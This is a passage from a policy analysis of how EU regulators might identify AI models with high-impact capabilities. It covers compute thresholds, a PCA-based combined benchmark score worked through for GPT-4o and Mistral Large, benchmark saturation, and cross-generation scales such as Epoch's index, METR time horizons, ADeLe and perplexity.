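A model can also improve without further training by using more compute on each answer. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores much higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, with the same training compute. Erben and colleagues argue that a threshold for developers need not cover such methods because people apply them after development, but this is not very convincing when the developer builds and sells the effort settings. A better defence of the threshold is that all the leading companies now offer long reasoning, so it may change the ranking of their models less than it changes their scores. Even so, two models with equal training compute can differ widely in what they achieve for a user willing to pay.

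### A growing number of models

Epoch AI's list is the most detailed public count of models above the threshold. It lists 33 models that probably exceed 10^25 FLOP and mentions another 22 that might. The list ends around mid-2025, so the true number in December 2026 must be higher. It isn't a count of labelled models, since it includes Behemoth and covers models whether or not they are on sale in the EU. It also counts different versions of the same base model as one model.

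Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold vary widely. For three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, the projections by Erben and colleagues ranged from 25 models to 2,007. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Part of the growth comes from cheaper computing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so smaller companies can gradually afford to reach a fixed threshold.

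The presumption becomes less accurate as more models exceed the threshold. Suppose that 15 models qualify as the most advanced and that all of them exceed 10^25 FLOP. If 33 models are above the threshold, the presumption is right about fewer than half of them. With 103 models it would be right about 15% of them, and with 306 about 5%. Some of those models will have left the market, which improves the figures a little. But the presumption would still be wrong about most models above the threshold, and a legal presumption should normally be right in most cases.

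This matters because the label doesn't stand for a fixed level of ability; the Commission says that it may change the threshold so that it continues to "single out the most advanced models". A long list also strains the regulator, whose evaluation unit has too few staff to examine a hundred models closely. The unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

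### The proposal to raise the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which published it in October 2025 in a collection meant to inform policy under the Act. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

Erben and colleagues argue that how regulators should adjust the compute threshold depends on its purpose. Regulators should lower it as algorithms improve if it is meant to mark a constant level of capability, but raise it as training runs grow if it is meant to identify the leading models. They choose the second purpose and propose aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They want the enforcement authority to review the threshold twice a year and employ permanent experts who follow the field between reviews. For strong models that fall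 below the threshold, they rely on the Commission's power to designate models individually.

This is the right order for a definition based on rank, but the proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP did not fit the target when the study appeared. Epoch AI gives compute estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and only two exceed the threshold: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Even if all eight models without estimates also exceeded it, the total would be only ten. The fit has probably improved since then as training runs have grown, but it would not last. If training compute grows four- to five-fold a year, it would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half. The regular reviews are therefore more important than the particular number.

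Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would have included Gemini 1.0 Ultra and excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A moving threshold can limit how many models qualify, but it still selects the models that used the most compute, some of which are old and inefficient.

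### California's higher line

California already sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than that amount. As in the EU, the total is cumulative, and according to 虎嗅网 it includes retraining. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company can exceed the compute threshold and still avoid them.

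EU law treats training compute as evidence that a model matches the most advanced ones, and the provider can dispute that inference. California defines a frontier model by its training compute, so a model qualifies even if its developer proves that it is mediocre, and it remains a frontier model long after others have overtaken it. California's approach avoids arguments about benchmarks and reference models, but it also covers some models that no longer matter.

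The Californian approach has a more serious weakness, which is that it can miss highly capable models below its compute threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could be the most capable in the world and still not be a frontier model under SB 53. The Commission could designate the same model individually, so a high compute threshold is less risky for the EU than for California.

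## A benchmark score compared with a reference model

Benchmarks can reveal a strong model that its developer trained with little compute, which a compute threshold would miss. The most detailed plan for using them under the Act comes from Hobbhahn and colleagues, who wrote it for the Joint Research Centre in 2025. A provider would run its model on a fixed set of benchmarks and combine the results into one score. The model would count as having high-impact capabilities if it scored at least as high as a reference model, which the enforcement authority would choose.

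### Choosing the tests

The plan has five criteria for benchmarks. A benchmark should be generally accepted. A regulator might check this by looking for more than 100 citations, or for companies that use the benchmark to compare their leading models. It should measure general capabilities, or add skills that the rest of the set lacks. It must not be saturated, and it must be public, so that providers can test their own models. It should not cost much more than $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days.

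Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a basket of six:

| Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science questions that can take an expert over half an hour |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest problems in a large collection of competition mathematics |
| HumanEval | Short programming exercises |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of its 500 tasks) | Repairing real faults in open-source software |
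| MLE-bench (the "lite" selection) | Machine-learning engineering |

For the first four benchmarks, the model reasons step by step without seeing worked examples, and the tester averages three runs for all but MMLU-Pro. In the last two, the model works as an agent, with tools for running commands and editing code. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't ask for the best possible tools, because they want to compare models under equal conditions rather than find the most a model can do.

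Some of the criteria conflict. Providers can test themselves on public questions, but those questions also end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. The plan therefore allows the authority to keep hidden test sets as a check. Cutting SWE-bench Verified to 50 tasks saves money but makes each task worth two percentage points. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error (the typical error from using a limited number of tasks) is about seven points.

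Some evidence supports letting providers run the tests. Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA scores with its own runs and found that most matched closely.

### Where the method comes from

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method the plan uses to combine scores. A scaling law is an empirical rule for how a model's errors fall as its developer uses more compute for training. To find one, researchers normally train a series of models of different sizes with the same recipe, which few can afford. Ruan and colleagues instead gathered the results of 77 public models on eight common benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer built in much the same way at different sizes.

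Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. One number per model captured nearly 80% of the variation in the results, and three numbers captured about 97%. Within each family, the first number rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

θ and ν differ between families because some developers turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues call the result an observational scaling law because they found it by observing existing models.

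They then used the combined scores, with data from 47 weaker models, to forecast how 30 stronger models would do on tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. These forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on training compute. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of much weaker models. In May 2024 they published forecasts for models that did not exist yet, and these matched the results of 20 later models well, including Llama 3.1 405B.

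Under Recital 111 of the Act, measures should predict generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Ruan and colleagues provide good evidence that a combined benchmark score predicts the first two, because their score predicted results on tasks outside the basket. Their work is not evidence about systemic risk, since none of those tasks tested the ability to cause large-scale harm. They also used simple prompting and left methods that need heavy computation at the time of use to later research, although the leading models now depend on such methods.

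### How several scores become one

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many related measurements with a few. For example, a chart could show each model as a dot, with its mathematics test score on the horizontal axis and its programming test score on the vertical axis. If strong models do well on both tests, the dots form a long, sloping cloud. PCA finds the line through the cloud along which the dots are most spread out. A model's position along that line is its first principal component, or PC1.

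The second component is a model's position along a line at right angles to the first component's line. It measures how the model departs from the general pattern, such as by being better at mathematics than expected from its programming score. With four benchmarks the cloud of points has four dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

Hobbhahn and colleagues first standardise the scores. For each benchmark they subtract the average score of all the models and divide by a measure of how widely the scores vary, so that a test with widely scattered results does not dominate. PCA then gives each benchmark a coefficient, and a model's score is

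PC1 = sum over benchmarks of: coefficient × (model's score − average score) / spread

The averages, spreads and coefficients stay fixed once the regulator has calculated them, so the whole procedure reduces to a weighted sum. Hobbhahn and colleagues worked it out in early 2025 for 33 models, some of them already one or two years old, on the first four benchmarks in the basket. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the benchmarks listed from the largest weight to the smallest, the formula is:

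score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A score of zero is the average of those 33 models, and perfect marks on all four tests would give 4.90. The example leaves out the two agent benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much they would count.

GPQA has the largest weight because the models' GPQA scores varied least, and dividing by a small spread makes each point count for more. The four benchmarks were almost equally informative in the PCA, each contributing between 23% and 26% to PC1.

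Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version with equal weights or weights that the authority sets. They expect it to lose very little, and their data support this, since a plain average of the four published scores gives the same top ten models in the same order. PCA is therefore most useful for justifying the decision to add the scores, and a regulator could use the average, which is far easier to explain to a court.

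### A worked example

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general model of 2024, as the reference in their example. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, was just below it.

| | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weighted | Mistral Large's result | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
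| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

The published scores, 0.993 and 0.942, differ slightly from those in the table because the printed weights are rounded. Mistral Large was better at mathematics and worse at everything else, and it missed the cut-off by 0.051.

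The published figures also show how small that gap is, although Hobbhahn and colleagues do not do the calculation. Dividing 0.051 by GPQA's weight of 3.27 gives 0.016, so the gap equals about 1.6 percentage points on GPQA. The benchmark has 198 questions, according to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing firm Vals AI, so about three more correct answers would have brought Mistral Large level with GPT-4o.

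When a model gets around 43% of 198 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 198), or about 3.5 points, which is more than twice the gap between the two models. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 5 points.

Both models answered the same questions, which reduces the error in the difference between their scores, because an unusually hard set lowers both. The size of the reduction depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 3.5 points. The example therefore gives no good reason to think that GPT-4o is more capable than Mistral Large, yet only one of them would get the label.

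The choice of tester can matter even more. Vals AI measured 47.7% for Mistral Large on GPQA, while Hobbhahn and colleagues had 41.9%. With the higher figure, Mistral Large would score 1.13 and pass easily. But Vals AI also got higher results for GPT-4o, between 50% and 54% depending on the version, which would raise the cut-off to at least 1.20. A regulator has to test the reference model and the candidate in the same way, or differences in test set-up could determine the result.

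### The choice of reference model

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary. By July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic choices. Neither is among the 33 models, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, is. Nine models, including GPT-4o itself, reach GPT-4o's score, and only two reach o1-preview's.

Choosing the reference model in a ranked list determines how many models qualify. PCA ranks the models but doesn't show where "most advanced" begins. The choice of reference model also affects the verdicts far more than the technical choices do. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview changes seven of the nine verdicts, while replacing the PCA weights with a plain average changes none.

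Under the plan, the threshold should fall between the least capable of the most advanced models and the most capable model outside that group. This is a fair reading of Article 3(64), but the authority still has to decide which models belong in the group, as it does under the definition itself.

### Screening in three steps

Most models are nowhere near the frontier, and running every test on them would waste money. The plan therefore lets providers stop early:

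1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is out.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the combined score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the percentages as illustrative. They leave it slightly unclear whether a model drops out at the second step if it misses one minimum or only if it misses both. In their summary, they refer to poor performance on "individual benchmarks", which suggests that missing one is enough.

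On that reading, the screen works well on their own data. Fourteen of the 33 models pass the first step and eleven pass the second. The eleven include all nine models that reach GPT-4o's score, plus Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro. The provider of a weak model would usually need to run only one cheap test, which most developers run anyway.

Excellent programming can make up for mediocre general knowledge in the formula's weighted sum, but not in the screen, where a model with 64% on MMLU-Pro never reaches the programming tests. An authority worried about very capable software agents might want to run at least one agent benchmark earlier, despite the cost.

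### Scores against compute

The example includes the three models whose training compute was estimated in the previous section from their size and training data. For all three, the score and the compute threshold lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model has high-impact capabilities.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Combined score | Reaches GPT-4o's 0.993? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
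| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | no | 1.827 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | no | 1.108 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | yes | 0.523 | no |

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case. It exceeds the cut-off by 0.834, equivalent to about 25 points on GPQA, so no plausible measurement error would change the result. The result for Qwen2.5-72B is much less certain because its margin of 0.115 is equivalent to 3.5 points on GPQA, which is one standard error.

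Llama 405B may have failed partly because of how it was tested. Hobbhahn and colleagues recorded a GPQA score of 35.9% for it, while Vals AI measured 50.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, a later Meta model less than a fifth of the size. If the 405B model had also scored 50%, its combined score would have been 0.98, just under the threshold. A tester who got better results from Llama might also get better results from GPT-4o, so this does not prove that Llama should pass.

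If a carefully measured score and a compute total lead to different conclusions, the score should carry more weight because the legal definition concerns capabilities. Such conflicts are normal because model families can differ in how much capability they gain from the same compute, as those studied by Ruan and colleagues do. The large disadvantage of a score is that, unlike compute, it is not available until the model exists.

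### A stable ranking and an unstable verdict

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether small changes would affect their results. They compared the rankings before and after each change using Kendall's tau, which is based on the order of every pair of models. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order, 0 if half the pairs swap, and −1 if all of them swap. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs swapped.

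| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points added to the scores | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed before calculating the weights | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The study reports two values for the largest amount of noise. The higher one is probably right, because no whole number of swapped pairs among 33 models would give the lower one.

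These are good results for a ranking, and Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes. But most of the 528 pairs compare models with very different scores, such as o1-preview and Llama 2, and no reasonable change would reverse their order. The label depends only on the 32 pairs that include the reference model, and above all on the few models just above or below it.

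Removing one benchmark can change which models get the label. If the regulator drops HumanEval and leaves the other three weights as they are, Mistral Large overtakes GPT-4o by 0.02 and gets the label. If the regulator drops MATH-level-5 instead, Qwen2.5-72B falls below GPT-4o and loses it. In the study's own tests, which recalculate the weights, removing either benchmark left tau above 0.92.

A regulator could deal with this by treating the cut-off as a band. One standard error on GPQA moves the combined score by about 0.115, so a 95% margin for that benchmark alone is roughly 0.23 on either side. Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini fall within that distance of GPT-4o. The regulator could order more tests for models in the band and classify the rest on the score alone.

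It could also put the line in a gap between models. The widest gap in the upper part of the list is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.779 and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 1.337, a difference equivalent to over 13 points on GPQA. A cut-off in the middle of that gap would cover six models, and ordinary measurement error would rarely move any of them below it. Using a reference model puts the line exactly at one model's score, often with other models close to it on both sides.

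### What the first component leaves out

In the example, the first three components explain 69%, 18% and 6% of the variation in the scores. The first component, PC1, therefore leaves out almost a third of the variation, compared with about a fifth in the data that Ruan and colleagues used. They kept three components for their forecasts because that gave the best results in most of their experiments. Hobbhahn and colleagues use only the first, which suits a legal test of overall capability. However, the evidence that the method predicts performance on new tasks comes mainly from the three-component version.

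There is also some doubt about what PC1 measures. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applied PCA to 19 reasoning and language tasks. The first component explained at least 73% of the variation, and in a typical case it correlated moderately with model size. Kearns argues that such a component is partly a proxy for size, and that PCA ignores measurement error, treating every difference between scores as real.

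Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates size, capability and error. Its average error in predicting results on unseen tasks was 1.16, against 1.47 for PCA, but the difference was not statistically significant. The objection about size does little to weaken the case for the label, since larger models usually are more capable, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B show that the score reflects more than compute. The objection about measurement error is more serious because it matters most for models near the cut-off.

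### A strong model that failed the test

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their example as a proof of concept with "many known failures". The worst is the ranking of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. R1 came 31st of the 33 models, with a score of −2.658, while V3 came fifth. R1 writes long chains of reasoning, and in the tests it kept reaching the limit on how much text it could write before it gave an answer.

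R1 got 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so the three-step screen would have excluded it at the first test. The mistake was easy to spot because everyone involved knew that R1 was a strong model. With a new model from an unfamiliar company, a regulator might accept the low score as accurate. Under the plan, the authority can replace the provider's result with its own if it gets a substantially better one with the same methods, but someone first has to suspect a problem and repeat the test.

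The data contain other strange results. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, got 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other tests. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 8.3% on MMLU-Pro but 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview. That MATH-level-5 score cannot reflect its real ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few missing entries with statistical estimates, and this may be one of them. Such errors also affect other models' scores, because the averages, spreads and weights in the formula come from the same data.

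They also caution that they have not fully shown what the components mean, that the score can be no more general than the benchmarks behind it, and that the components may change because the set of models and benchmarks changes so fast. They leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51, and they want any policy based on it to be flexible enough to switch to a better method.

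### Saturated tests and six-monthly updates

Under the plan, a benchmark is saturated when the three most capable models are all within one percentage point of its ceiling, which is normally 100%. The regulator may lower the ceiling if some of the official answers are wrong. By late 2026, at least five of the six benchmarks in the basket no longer distinguished well between the leading models.

Vals AI no longer runs GPQA-diamond on new models because it considers the test saturated. On 1 September 2026 the top three scores were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and 26 models scored above 90%. GPQA would still be usable under the plan's rule, because the leaders were about five points below 100%. The regulator would have to lower the ceiling to between 95.5% and 95.7% to retire the test.

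Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a rule that suits the label better because it checks whether the test can separate the models in dispute. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in the scores. On GPQA that gap was 1.5 points, but with 198 questions only a difference of more than about 4.4 points would be statistically clear. Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1 and is designed to assume more uncertainty than the number of questions implies. For these scores it is 0.97, which falls in their highest category.

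The rest of the basket is in no better shape:

- **MMLU-Pro.** The three best scores on Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro* page are 89.8%, 89.5% and 89.5%, all from models of late 2025. VentureBeat reported that the firm had removed the test from its Intelligence Index.
- **MATH-level-5.** OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 95.2% in the data of Hobbhahn and colleagues. On MATH-500, a different selection from the same collection, the top three models had between 96.0% and 96.4% when Vals AI retired it, according to Vals AI's *MATH 500* page of January 2026.
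- **HumanEval.** Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausibly saturated by May 2025, and Akhtar and colleagues use it as an example of a saturated test.
- **SWE-bench Verified.** OpenAI, which created this version of the test, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two problems with the benchmark. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score around 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. It now recommends a different test, SWE-bench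 Pro.

The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so the cut-off has to be near the top of the scale, where saturated benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. A model with 90% on MMLU-Pro, 95% on GPQA, 96% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval would score about 4.3 on the published formula. The maximum is 4.90, which leaves about 0.6 points for all later progress. A saturated benchmark can still separate strong models from weak ones. GPQA, for example, would work well for deciding whether a model is better than GPT-4o, which got less than half the questions right.

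Hobbhahn and colleagues expected benchmarks to saturate and recommended updating the method every six months. At each update, the authority would replace saturated benchmarks, move the threshold to follow the leading models, and revise the testing instructions. Some models would then drop out of the class. This pace seems about right, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes tests that were meant to last for years but were saturated within months. The plan came out in October 2025, so two updates would already have been due.

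Keeping the questions secret is unlikely to make the updates less frequent. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, with no meaningful difference between public and private ones, though only eight of the 60 were private. Secrecy can reduce contamination, but it does not stop models from getting better at the task. Benchmarks with more questions distinguished between models for longer, which is a reason to be careful about shortening tests to save money.

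Updating the basket would also make old and new scores incomparable, because replacing even one benchmark changes the averages, the spreads and the weights. GPT-4o's score of 0.993, for example, applies only to a basket that includes HumanEval. After each update, the authority would have to retest the reference model and every model near the threshold, and some of the older models might no longer be available. The basket might also change between the time a provider starts training a model and the time the authority assesses it.

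## Scales that compare models across generations

A model's percentage score depends on how hard the test is. GPT-4o got 88.7% on MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but 73.5% on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. If an older model got 80% on MMLU and a newer one got 80% on MMLU-Pro, nobody could tell from those scores how much better the newer model is.

Keeping the old test doesn't work either, because scores level off as they near its ceiling. OpenAI's MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, but only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating.

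The Act compares a model with the leading models of its own time, and a regulator could do this by giving them all the same new test. But the regulator needs a common unit to measure how far a cut-off moved at the last update, or to compare newer models with an old one that nobody can run any more. Four methods provide such a unit, and each holds something constant while the tests change.

| Method | What stays constant | What the score expresses |
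|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | The estimated difficulty of each benchmark | Capability in arbitrary points |
| Time horizon | The time people need for each task | Length of task a model completes half the time |
| Annotated demand levels | A written rubric for rating questions | A level for each ability |
| Perplexity | A sample of text the model has not seen | How well the model predicts the text |

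### Estimating difficulty from test results

Exam boards use item response theory to compare students who sat different papers. Applied to AI, it gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models just above that point from models just below it. In an invented example with a = 1, two models take an easy benchmark and a hard one:

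| | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (C = 2) | 88% | 27% |
| Newer model (C = 4) | 98% | 73% |

The models are two units apart on both tests, but their scores differ by 10 percentage points on the easy test and 46 on the hard one. In the formula, saturation means that a large difference in capability barely changes the score near the top of a test.

Models tested on both benchmarks link them. Suppose the older model scored 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at C = 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. If a third model, never tested on the easy benchmark, then scores 88% on the hard one, it is two units above that difficulty, at C = 5.

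A single linking model is a weak basis for this. If the older model had scored 35% on the hard benchmark, the estimated difficulty would have been about 2.6, and every model placed through that link would have been 0.4 lower on the scale. Researchers therefore use many models and benchmarks and estimate all the values together, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses many public benchmarks to compare models across generations. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks, so nobody has to run every test on every model.

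The formula does not determine the size of a unit or the position of zero. Epoch AI once described the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 as about 0.6 units, and the same improvement is 12 points on the current index. In the current list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, both with no margin of error, so these two models evidently set the scale. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

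| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | 129.1 | 124.1 to 130.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | 122.9 to 130.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
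| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The index places R1 well above V3, avoiding the worst failure of the principal-component score, which ranked R1 31st of 33 models. But it does not reliably separate models with similar scores. If GPT-4o were the reference model, Qwen2.5-72B would get the label by 0.02 points and Llama 3.1 405B would miss it by 0.08, although each of their intervals is more than six points wide. The top four models are within 1.5 points of one another, and each one's interval includes the scores of the other three. A cut-off on this scale would therefore also need a band several points wide around it.

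The index is much more useful for measuring the speed of change. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At that rate, if the label covered every model within ten points of the leader, a new top model would keep the label for about eight and a half months. A regulator that reviewed the cut-off every six months would have to raise it by about seven points each time.

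### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

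To get the human times, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The curve has the same form as in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty.

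A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at many two-hour jobs, and the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work alone. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also times people who are new to the task, so the hours correspond to the work of a new freelancer rather than someone who knows the project.

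The estimates have become much less certain as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and when a model completes most of them, the data don't show where its success rate would fall to 50%.

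METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. By February, METR (2026) called that set nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Adding longer tasks solves this only for a while. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time of the time horizon at about 129 days. At that rate, a model generation with a five-hour horizon would be followed about seven months later by one with a 16-hour horizon. Having people attempt longer tasks also gets expensive, because one person's attempt at a 160-hour task takes four working weeks.

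METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also warns in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

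The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, turning a 12-hour horizon into one of about 5 or 28 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Errors like these shift all the models' horizons in the same direction, so they have little effect on how the models rank but a large effect on which models cross a legal threshold set in hours.

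Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

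### Rating what each question demands

Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe) is a procedure that rates individual questions by the abilities they require. Each ability has a written rubric with levels from 0, for questions that don't need the ability, to 5 or higher. An annotator, usually a language model, applies the rubrics to every question. For example, adding up a restaurant bill might be level 1 for quantitative reasoning, and a hard olympiad proof might be level 5.

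The tester then compares the model's success rate at each level. Suppose a model answers 95% of level 2 questions correctly, 80% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 15% at level 5. Its ability is 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time. When a benchmark saturates, the tester can rate new questions with the same rubric, without having to find old models that can take both tests.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, recommend ADeLe for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all, which comes before any question about the high-impact label. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre. Starting with 14 cognitive abilities, taken partly from psychologists' theories of human intelligence, they chose four domains to test:

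- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The tester scores the model in each of four domains relative to human performance, then combines the scores into one measure of generality. Burden and colleagues leave the pass mark to later legal and technical decisions.

Article 3(63) requires "significant generality", and this framework tests for that more directly than the Commission's indicative test, which relies on training compute and the kind of output a model produces. To use the framework for the high-impact label, the regulator would also have to compare a model's levels with those of the leading models and decide in how many domains they must match.

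### How well a model predicts text

A language model learns in pre-training by predicting the next token, and testers can measure how well it does this on text it has never seen. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing between four equally likely options.

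On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that progress in prediction underlies most progress in AI, and that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform common safety standards. Pachocki suggested that developers could agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past one until people were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

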